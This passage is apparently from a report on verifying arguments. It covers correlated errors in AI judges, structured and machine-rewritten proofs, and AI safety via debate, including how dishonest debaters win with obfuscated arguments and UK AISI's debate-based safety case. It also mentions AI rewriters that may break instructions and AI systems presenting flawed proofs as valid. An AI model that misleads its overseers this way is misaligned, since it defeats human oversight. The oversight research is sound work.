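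Three independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict only 1.8% of the time. The real panel of three leading models was wrong 6.7% of the time, barely better than a single judge. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

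Suppose we replace the fallible reader from earlier, who notices a bad step 60% of the time, with five AI checkers of the same quality. If their errors were independent, all five would miss a bad step about 1% of the time. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.56. A simple model has the five act as one checker in 56% of cases and independently in the rest. They then all miss the bad step 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.4⁵ of the time, or about 23%. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring this below 22%.

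In this model, a step that all five approve is still suspect. Their approval cuts the odds that it is bad only to about a quarter of what they were, roughly what one and a half independent checks would achieve, while five independent approvals would cut them to a seventy-fifth. The exact figures depend on the model, which predicts that a majority of the three leading judges will be wrong 5.3% of the time, a little less than the actual 6.7%. The correlation of 0.56 is a bigger source of uncertainty, because it comes from comparing pairs of answers, and errors in checking proofs could be more or less correlated.

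The limited evidence about proofs isn't reassuring. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some AI systems "proved" it by inventing a property that the objects don't have. Human graders knew the statement was false and gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. This is only one problem, but a panel of those judges would have approved the proofs almost unanimously. A checker may also miss the same errors as the author. An automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), built on OpenAI's o3, misgraded 28.9% of o3's own proofs, a higher rate than for any other model's proofs. However, o3's proofs may just have been harder to grade.

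A more varied panel can help, within limits. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best models did better on their own, because the smaller models made many errors of their own. Varying the method may help more than varying the models. A later section describes how judges working from the whole text fail on different problems from judges working from a structured version.

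A checker that finds a bad step in an argument can point to it, and the reader can examine that step herself. Voting also discards this advantage. If 14 models choose one answer to a multiple-choice question and the fifteenth chooses another, a reader can't tell from the votes alone whether the fifteenth is right. One objection that holds up should outweigh 14 approvals, so a panel is more useful for collecting specific objections than for counting votes. Somebody then has to rule out the false alarms, and a flaw that no checker notices still gets through.

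### Checks with and without a guarantee

Someone who knows that a checker will cast out nines can cheat by adding 9 to his answer. The checker can guard against this by waiting until he has answered, then picking one of the 168 prime numbers below 1,000 at random and comparing remainders after dividing by that prime instead of by 9. She misses an error only if her prime divides the difference between his answer and the right one. If that difference is less than ten billion, it has at most ten different prime factors, so her chance of missing the error is at most 10 in 168, or about 6%, whichever wrong answer he chose. A second random prime lowers the chance to below 0.4%.

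Freivalds' check and the PCP format have guarantees of this kind. The guarantees hold for every false claim, even one from an author who knows how the check works.

Cross-checks on informal arguments offer nothing comparable. Each covers certain kinds of error, and repeating it doesn't catch the errors outside its range. Combining checks that fail in different ways can catch more. If each of five checks missed half of all flaws, and they missed them independently, about 3% of flaws would escape all five. But the checks may not be independent. A subtle omission may well pass a numerical test, a second reader and a panel of models because nobody thought of it. Past experience can't show how often this happens, because the only errors on record are those that some check eventually caught.

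## Rewriting arguments as self-contained pieces

Instead of cross-checking an argument as written, one can rewrite it so that each piece contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who counted errors in published papers, has written nearly all his longer proofs this way since 1991. Three systems described in 2026 use language models to do something similar with arguments by people or AI.

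### Lamport's structured proofs

Lamport used to write proofs as other mathematicians do, as a series of lemmas, each followed by a mix of prose and formulas. In a note on his first paper on the subject, *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls getting lost in the details and forgetting what he had already proved. Programmers handle complexity by nesting small units inside larger ones, so he tried the same with proofs. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) explains his method, in which the author numbers every statement and lists under it the earlier statements and outside results it relies on.

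He demonstrates the method on a short proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that if a function f has a positive slope everywhere in an interval, then f is increasing on that interval. In ordinary prose, the proof goes roughly as follows.

> Take two points a and b in the interval, with a smaller than b. Somewhere between them, the slope of f equals (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). The slope is positive everywhere in the interval, so this fraction is positive. Since b − a is also positive, f(b) is larger than f(a).

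The structured version looks like this, with Lamport's wording slightly changed:

```
1. It is enough to suppose that
      1.1  a and b are points in the interval
      1.2  a < b
   and to show that f(b) > f(a).
   Why: this is what "increasing" means.
2. At some point between a and b, the slope is (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
   Why: 1.1, 1.2, the existence of a slope everywhere in the
   interval, and the Mean Value Theorem.
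3. The slope is positive everywhere between a and b.
   Why: 1.1 and the theorem's hypothesis.
4. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0.
   Why: 2 and 3.
5. The theorem holds.
   Why: b − a > 0 by 1.2, so f(b) > f(a) by 4, and by 1 that is enough.
```

Most of the extra text gives reasons. The prose version doesn't mention the Mean Value Theorem (a smooth curve has, at some point, the same slope as the straight line between its ends).

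Rewriting the proof also exposed a gap. The prose version begins by taking two points in the interval, but Spivak's definition allows an interval with only one point, or none, so nobody can prove that two such points exist. The proof only has to show that f(b) is larger than f(a) for any two such points that do exist. An expert understands this without noticing, but the prose version leaves it out. Lamport's format requires the author to explain it, because every proof must end by deriving the statement the author set out to prove.

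A reader who doubts a step can ask for a further level of detail. Lamport suggests that authors imagine a curious child who keeps asking why. For step 2, the answer is:

```
2.1  f has a slope everywhere from a to b.
     Why: 1.1 and the theorem's hypothesis.
2.2  f has no breaks from a to b.
     Why: 2.1 and Theorem 1.
2.3  Step 2 holds.
     Why: 1.2, 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
```

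This brings out another unstated premise. The Mean Value Theorem requires a curve without breaks. Spivak proves that a curve with a slope everywhere has no breaks, but he does so 36 pages earlier, and the short proof doesn't refer to that result.

Writing the horse proof in this format would have required stating "some horse belongs to both groups" as a separate step and giving a reason for it. The only available reason requires n to be at least 2.

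But an author can also write down a bad reason. Lamport was able to rediscover an error in a textbook proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which is about comparing the sizes of infinite sets, only by writing a structured version of the proof. A mathematician who tried to repeat this found the error only after several hours, while typing up his handwritten version to send to Lamport. Lamport concludes that structured proofs make it possible to eliminate errors but don't guarantee it.

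### Bringing distant information into one place

The essay *Making Reasoning Obviously Locally Correct* applies the same idea to a well-known false proof that 2 = 1. The proof sets x equal to y and, after some algebra, cancels x − y from both sides of an equation. This step looks routine in the short version, but the long version requires citing the rule that every number except zero has a reciprocal, and therefore proving that x − y isn't zero. The proof can't be completed because x equals y, which makes x − y zero.

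The essay also describes the programmer Joel Spolsky's convention for naming variables. If a website displays text exactly as a user typed it, the user can insert malicious code, so the program must first convert the text to a harmless form. The line that reads the text and the line that displays it may be pages apart, and neither looks wrong alone. Spolsky therefore starts the names of all variables that hold unconverted text with "us", for "unsafe string", and those that hold safe text with "s". A reader can then see that a line is wrong if it displays `usName` or copies `usName` into `sName`, without reading any other code.

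Rewriting an argument as self-contained pieces can confine an error to a single step when it was previously spread across several. In the hospital report discussed earlier, a reader had to see two distant passages to notice that "waiting time" had changed its meaning. If the writer had to quote the definition of each term in every piece that used it, the wrong definition would appear next to the claim about treatment. A random sample would then be as likely to include this error as any other single bad step.

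### Pseudo-Formalization

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model does the rewriting. The model divides a proof into modules, each with its premises, a conclusion and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A module can use the conclusions of other modules, but not circularly. It can also inherit assumptions, such as "in this section, S is a vector space", from a larger unit.

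The model first rewrites the proof as modules, compares the result with the original and corrects any differences. It then checks each module separately. The input to each check is the module, any inherited assumptions and the statements of the results the module uses, which the model assumes are correct. Next, the model checks the reported errors against the original proof to determine which are genuine. The system repeats the whole process up to eight times and counts an error if it is reported in any run.

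Checking modules separately should help because language models tend to do worse on longer inputs. Barkallah and colleagues prove that if the modules are short and not too deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof, although the number of checks still grows.

One example comes from an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proved that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma cited this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model checking the lemma was given both statements, and it flagged the inference as invalid because the set could contain 2 and −3.

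Barkallah and colleagues tested Pseudo-Formalization on 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, with every step labeled correct or incorrect. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, for every stage. For comparison, the same model read each proof whole and judged its steps. After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged about 40% fewer steps per proof.

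Pseudo-Formalization was also tested on 35 research papers containing 40 errors that their authors later corrected. It found more of these errors than the comparison method and raised fewer other objections. Both methods still missed about half of the known errors after eight runs. The test counted an error as found if the model flagged the right lemma or theorem, even if its objection was mistaken.

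The final stage makes it hard to tell how much the modules contribute, because the model has the whole original proof again and may report errors that no module check found. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second look at the full text.

### Theoria

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers a question and another stage rewrites its reasoning as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far. The reason for each move to a new state must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate checkers then test whether that reason accounts for every change between the two states.

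In the earlier step from xy = xz to y = z, the rewriter could give "computation" as the reason, but dividing by x is allowed only if x isn't zero. If the previous state doesn't include "x is not zero", the checker should reject the move. The rewriter then has to add that premise in a separate step, with its own reason.

Theoria also filters out pedantic objections and can add a standard convention if that convention has a published source. After a limited number of repair attempts, it either certifies the answer or declines to.

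Saldivar and Slivinski ran it on 185 expert-level problems, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. The model that produced the answers was right on 83.8% of all 185 problems. However, simpler checkers did equally well. When two other models each rated every answer as a whole, 97 and 98 of their 105 highest-rated answers were correct.

A flawed argument can also reach the right answer, so the 91.4% doesn't measure the share of certified arguments without a bad step. Saldivar and Slivinski give a second figure of 100%, which also counts an answer as correct if it disagrees with the key but is defensible. That figure seems too high, since their panel of four AI judges clearly sided with the key on one of the nine disputed answers.

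A test on 95 machine-written proofs, each with one planted error, gives better evidence about the format. Theoria's checkers caught 94.7% of the errors, while a single judge that used the same model and read the whole proof caught 83.2%.

| Planted error | Number of proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by a single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
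| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nine of the eleven extra errors that Theoria caught were hidden premises. Saldivar and Slivinski had argued that the format should help with hidden premises and invented citations but not with arithmetic or misapplied theorems, and the results fit this. A checker that simply objected more often would probably have improved on every kind of error. Still, Saldivar and Slivinski don't say how many of the test's 15 sound proofs each method wrongly rejected.

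They acknowledge that some errors don't show up as a change that a checker could question. If the first state misreads "at most" as "at least", every later move can still be correct. A term can also shift its meaning so gradually that no single move looks wrong.

### Expanding steps instead of looking for faults

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, asks an AI agent to write out each step of a proof in more detail instead of looking for mistakes. The agent must list the statements the step takes from the proof, the outside results it uses and any routine facts. For the step "a² is even, so a is even", the agent lists two statements from the proof, that a² is even and that a is a whole number, and one outside result, that only even numbers have even squares.

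The agent marks a step as verified only if it can complete the derivation and support every outside result with a proof or a precise source. It marks a step as flawed only if it can state a specific error, and then it re-examines that error. Otherwise the step stays open. If the agent makes no progress for five rounds in a row, the system rejects the proof, even though nobody has found an error.

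Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof, a challenge that sets research-level problems for AI systems. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 judges the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
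| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4 expands each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Expanding the steps gave as many correct verdicts as judging one sentence at a time. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, one more than the sentence-by-sentence method, but accepted one fewer valid proof. Rejecting all ten is encouraging, but a checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would also do so about 6% of the time. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws or non-trivial gaps, though Sun suspects the model had learned from public discussions of the problems.

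The agent failed to verify three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof assumed that a group was "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't require it. The other two took reciprocals of numbers that experts assume are positive but that could be zero under the stated definition. Rewriting exposes these assumptions but doesn't settle whether the proofs are acceptable or the agent raised false alarms, because that depends on what an author may leave unsaid.

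### Dividing the work

Once an argument is in self-contained pieces, different readers can check them at the same time. Fifty readers who took 20 pieces each could cover all 999 steps of the horse proof in roughly the time one reader needs for a spot-check. A statistician could take the statistical pieces and a lawyer the legal ones. A program could also check for circular reasoning, since the pieces list what they rely on.

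Rewriting makes errors easier to recognise, but somebody still has to read every piece. Each reader assumes the other pieces are correct, so her approval means little if a colleague skips his share. If the horse proof's bad step becomes one bad piece among 999, a random sample misses it as often as before, because rewriting doesn't spread the error through the text.

False alarms also add up over the pieces, as they do over steps. Barkallah and colleagues' competition proofs had about ten modules each, so a checker that wrongly rejected 5% of sound modules would reject at least one module in about 40% of sound proofs.

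### When the rewriting changes the argument

If the rewriter introduces an error, a checker may object, and comparing the piece with the original will show that the objection is a false alarm. If the rewriter removes an error, the piece passes, and nobody has a reason to look at the original. Barkallah and colleagues tell their model not to fix or strengthen anything, and Sun tells the agent not to replace a step with a different argument, but a language model may not follow these instructions.

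It's also hard to distinguish explaining an argument from repairing it. The student proof that divided Weber's mathematicians left out a standard theorem about primes. Those who accepted the proof would say that a rewriter who adds the theorem is filling in something obvious, while those who rejected it would say the rewriter is correcting an invalid proof.

A rewrite that repairs an argument may help someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true, as long as it still argues for the same claim. But it misleads someone who is grading the original or deciding how much to trust its author.

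### Length and the idea of a proof

Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof took about 40% more space on the page, though on a screen a reader can hide the details and open only those she needs. The overhead is larger when a language model does the work. Eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization on the competition proofs cost $264, compared with $30 for eight runs of the simpler method. Just over half of the $264 went on rewriting the proofs and checking the rewrites. Barkallah and colleagues say that running the simpler method more often would not match their results.

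Many mathematicians object that they understand a proof through its main idea, which a list of small steps obscures. One referee found Lamport's long proofs tedious because they did not separate the trivial parts from the surprising ones. A commenter on the essay on local correctness said that people's attention slips when they read pages of detailed symbols. A second referee of Lamport's paper thought that Lamport's structure might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable, but also wanted a few words about the idea at the start.

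Lamport considers the usual objections to the method emotional rather than rational. He recommends adding a short sketch of the idea at any level where it would help. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, he says that mathematicians who heard him speak about the method 20 years after his first talk were more open to it, but still not ready to try it.

The first referee's complaint matters for finding errors as well as for comfort. The referees Greiffenhagen interviewed look for the place where the difficulty must lie, and that place is harder to spot among hundreds of pieces in the same format. An author can use Lamport's sketches to point it out, but then the reader depends on the author to know where it is.

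Theoria's results suggest that it helps to check an argument both in pieces and as a whole. Theoria and one of the models that rated whole answers made only two of their errors on the same problems. When both accepted an answer, it was right in 74 of 77 cases (96%), compared with 91% and 92% for the two methods alone. However, the pair accepted 77 answers instead of 105, and either method might also have been right more often if it had accepted fewer.

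## Debate between AI systems, and arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A reader who has time to check only one step of an argument would do far better if someone who knew where the flaw was told her which step to check. An opponent who wants the argument to fail has a reason to tell her. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such opponents to supervise powerful AI systems. In their method, called *debate*, one system defends an answer and another attacks it. A person who could not check the whole answer decides which system wins, and developers train both systems to win.

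*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the change's author traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one line of the trace, which calls a library function. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the servers run.

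### A debate about a swimming pool

Suppose an AI system argues that a town can reopen its swimming pool by June without raising taxes. It divides this claim into three subclaims and can divide each of those into three more.

```
The town can reopen its pool by June without raising taxes.
  1. The town can pay for the repairs.
     1.1  The repairs will cost £400,000.
     1.2  A national grant will cover £300,000.
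     1.3  The council has saved the other £100,000.
  2. Ticket sales will cover the running costs.
     2.1  Running costs will be £200,000 a year.
     2.2  People will make 40,000 visits a year.
     2.3  The average ticket will cost £5.
  3. The work will finish by June.
     3.1  Builders can start at the beginning of January.
     3.2  The repairs will take four months.
     3.3  The safety inspection will take two weeks.
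```

The opponent has read the conditions of the grant, which pays only for new buildings. It attacks subclaim 1, so the author has to set out 1.1 to 1.3, and then it attacks 1.2. The judge looks up the conditions and rules against the author. She has read six subclaims and investigated one of the nine bottom-level ones. If she had picked one of those nine at random to investigate, she would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding the flaw.

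Debate saves the judge more work as the argument grows. With six levels instead of two, the argument would have 729 claims at the bottom, but the judge would read only 18 subclaims and investigate one.

If the argument is sound, the opponent has to attack a true claim and loses. The judge has still checked only one claim. Her ruling is evidence about the others because the opponent would have attacked a false one if it had found any. Suppose an argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, the judge never makes mistakes, and the opponent finds 95% of flaws. If the argument survives the debate, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 2%. But if the opponent can only guess which of 999 steps is bad, the chance stays at almost exactly 30%.

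### Three coins under cups

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers chose judges who did well on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but probably not solve the problem themselves.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. If the teammate's explanation didn't match the debater's, the judge could see the inconsistency.

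The researchers had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong, although neither can locate the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Here is a version with three coins, A, B and C, each under a cup that neither debater has lifted. The dishonest debater wants to prove that 7 is even.

```
7 is even.
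  1. Coin A shows heads.
     1.1  If coin B shows heads, then coin A shows heads.
     1.2  If 1.1 is true, then coin A shows heads.
  2. If coin A shows heads, then 7 is even.
     2.1  If coin C shows heads, then 2 is true.
     2.2  If 2.1 is true, then 2 is true.
```

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the four claims at the bottom is false, and the coins determine which.

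| Coin A | The coin that matters next | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | B shows heads | 1.1 |
| Tails | B shows tails | 1.2 |
| Heads | C shows heads | 2.1 |
| Heads | C shows tails | 2.2 |

The opponent knows that one of the four claims is false, but each is equally likely to be the false one. If the judge lifts the cups only after the opponent has chosen a claim to attack, the opponent wins a quarter of the time. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the claims with more coins. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, only one of them false, and the opponent's choice is no better than a random spot-check.

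In arguments about physics, a debater can use uncertain facts in place of coins. According to Barnes and Christiano, he looks for a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. It should also be one an honest debater might make. He argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many rounds, he has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

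As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments could be made for every physics question they had been studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

### Why a sound argument looks the same

If an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw that nobody can locate, an honest opponent can say only that there is a flaw somewhere and that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. The judge can check a step, but that step is certain to be correct if the argument is sound and has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being correct if it isn't.

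No simple rule solves this problem. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge sides with the author whenever the opponent can't locate a flaw, but if she sides with the opponent, anyone can defeat a long sound argument by saying it must contain a mistake. It doesn't help much if the judge carefully estimates probabilities instead. In some honest physics arguments, she often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

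An honest debater could try to persuade the judge that any competent opponent would have found a flaw in the argument if there were one. Sometimes the judge can easily assess this claim. For example, computers can quickly show that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater might claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The judge can learn that finding factors is extremely hard, so the opponent's failure to find one is only weak evidence that the number is prime. But in physics, a debater may know that an approach is suspicious only from having solved many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

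*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another way to test the author. The opponent secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the author whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The opponent already knows the answer, so if the copy can't give it, this suggests that the author was only pretending to know where the factors of the original number lie. But the test only works if the copy can't tell the planted problem from a real one, and for some kinds of problem, nobody can plant an answer without solving an equally hard problem. The researchers had not found a general version that works.

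Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to give up the effort saved by dividing an argument during the debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

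*Doubly-efficient debate* treats human judgement as an oracle. Algebraic encodings fail in this setting, so the method relies on competition between two debaters instead. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the judge needs to consult it only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to carry out the reasoning, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The method is called doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

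The coin argument would not work here. Both systems must be able to accurately predict a person's verdict on every step, so an honest opponent can go through the steps until it finds the bad one. Every step still gets read, but by an AI system instead of a person. The method fails if the opponent overlooks the bad step, or if the full argument is too long even for an AI system to write out. An AI system may also have learned, from millions of examples, a shortcut that would take an enormous number of steps to justify if each had to be small enough for a person to judge.

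People don't always give the same answer, so the paper also covers judgements that vary. Suppose the author is reviewing research on caffeine and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a serious flaw in a study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a number of people and compares the share who find one with 75%.

The number of people she has to ask depends on how sensitive the conclusion is. If changing every probability by a small amount δ can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K times δ, the number grows with K². The method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for 999 steps. But if the conclusion depends on every step, making each one 0.01% less likely to pass can make the conclusion almost 10% less likely, so K is about 999. Even when K is 1, the published version of the method requires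 millions of judgements, though a more careful analysis could presumably reduce this.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement that the opponent locate the flaw. The author, called the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives probabilities for them, including the chances that several are true together. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In each round, the prover earns points if the estimator's new probabilities move in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new probabilities.

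In the coin argument, an honest estimator can give each of the four bottom claims a 75% chance of being true but assign certainty to exactly one being false, so "7 is even" gets a probability of zero. The prover doesn't know which estimates to correct. If there are ten subclaims and one is false, the estimator gives each a 90% chance. The prover will probably pick a true one, but its estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, so the prover gains little by correcting it.

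A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument. It could claim that exactly one of 1,000 true subclaims is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover knows that they are all true, but it can only point to an error of 0.1 percentage points in each estimate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim cause an error of at most ρ times ε in the probability of the conclusion. For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. The conclusion changes only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If somebody picks 15 of the 60 at random and declares them wrong, each has a 25% chance of being picked, and the conclusion always fails. So an error of 25 percentage points in the probability of each of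 these studies can cause an error of 100 points in the probability of the conclusion, and ρ is 4.

| Argument | Supports that must fail | Value of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 90 studies, with 60 in favour | 15 of 60 | 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| A chain of 999 essential steps | 1 of 999 | 999 |

If the prover can divide the question into stable subclaims that it can answer correctly, it can win by being honest, whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, an honest estimator can win on average over many questions, though not necessarily on each one, with a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Each claim must have only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor that grows exponentially with their number. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and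 about a billion for ten.

The method therefore rejects sound but unstable arguments along with flawed ones, which makes it less useful but no less safe. This excludes most mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean instead. Like Chen and colleagues, they distrust conclusions that a few mistaken judgements could overturn. However, a correct contract or safety plan may have no stable version.

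The paper's definition of stability caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Back to random sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method for the same stable arguments. One debater, the author, states which subclaims are true, and the opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, the author loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The opponent doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

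If the author's answer is wrong, each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. Suppose each of the 90 studies rests on a similar vote among 90 smaller claims, which makes 8,100 claims at the bottom. A single debate still catches a wrong answer at least one time in 16, and 47 debates catch it about 95% of the time. These rates hold for every question, however the author hides the errors.

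The opponent is again spot-checking, which works here because the conclusion can be wrong only if many subclaims are wrong. Dividing a chain of steps differently doesn't make spot-checking work. If the author splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times, ρ is only 2 at each level, but an opponent who picks a half at random each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the single bad step.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With d levels, any such method that is reliable needs roughly ρ^d verdicts, counting both those the judge asks for and those the opponent predicts. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which reduces the judge's work but may still require the opponent to examine every step.

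### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It concerns an AI system that does research for its developer in an offline data centre. The system works for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The safety case has four main claims.

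| Claim | What it depends on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate well | Debaters that don't deliberately avoid good arguments | Nobody knows how to guarantee this |
| Debating well leads to correct answers almost every time | No winning obfuscated arguments, stable reasoning and good human judgement | UK AISI doesn't yet know how to support the stability assumption |
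| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Continued training through debate | The system can make mistakes before training corrects them |
| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | A setting in which harm requires many bad actions | Many important uses are not like this |

All four claims have to hold, so doubts about them add up. UK AISI says the argument is not very strong with current techniques and presents the gaps as research problems. One gap is that an author could define the same term differently in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this, though the kind of questioning that Barnes and Christiano introduced may prevent it.

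Under the last two claims, debate could assure the developer that few of the system's outputs are wrong, as sampling a batch does for a factory, but the developer would be assuming that no single wrong output would be disastrous. UK AISI proposes a stricter test for the final research paper, which would have to pass several debates about whether it contains false claims. This would help if the debates failed independently, but they could all miss a flaw that no debater can locate.

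### Whether judges choose the right side

A debater who finds a flaw must also get the judge to recognise it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements, and those who were less confident benefited more. The paper also reports more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges. In most of these, debate did not help nearly as much, and in some it made the models less accurate.

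The poor results for AI judges matter because UK AISI's plan uses an AI system that imitates human judges. The good results for people don't show whether an opponent can find one bad step in a very long argument. In 2025 UK AISI noted that most earlier experiments had used simple debates with few levels, and it listed as an open question whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted.

Other papers from 2026 are more critical. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* objects that the method relies on biased judges, and cites research on confirmation bias in people who oversee AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that even honest debaters may reveal information they shouldn't, so correct answers are not the only concern.

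In the earlier calculation, an opponent who found 95% of flaws lowered the chance that an argument was flawed from 30% to 2%. If the judge rules correctly on 80% of the steps she examines, the chance falls only to about 11%. Adding more judges may not help much, because training a debater to win rewards it for finding arguments that mislead most of them.

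## Where AI-written arguments go wrong, and how often checkers notice

All the methods described so far depend on a person or AI system recognising a bad step when they read it. How often they do depends partly on what the bad steps look like. The most detailed evidence comes from mathematics, where experts have read AI-written proofs closely and published their findings.

### Ten unpublished questions

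In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research under the name First Proof. They had already answered every question, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had kept the answers off the internet. They put the questions to GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author then commented on the best answers (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

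Only two questions got a correct answer. One of these answers was better than the human solution because it needed less computation, although its main idea was already in an earlier paper that the AI did not cite. On another question, ChatGPT said it could not find an answer and offered a weaker result instead. Most of the other answers were presented as proofs but were wrong or had serious gaps.

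OpenAI also tried an unreleased model on all ten questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct without expert review. Even with experts' help, the company was unsure of its score. It first said six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI then lowered the number to five because it no longer believed its proof for the second question.

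### A false premise about random fields

Martin Hairer's question was about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory that generates random fields in three-dimensional space. He asked whether adding the same smooth function to every field would leave the same events with probability zero.

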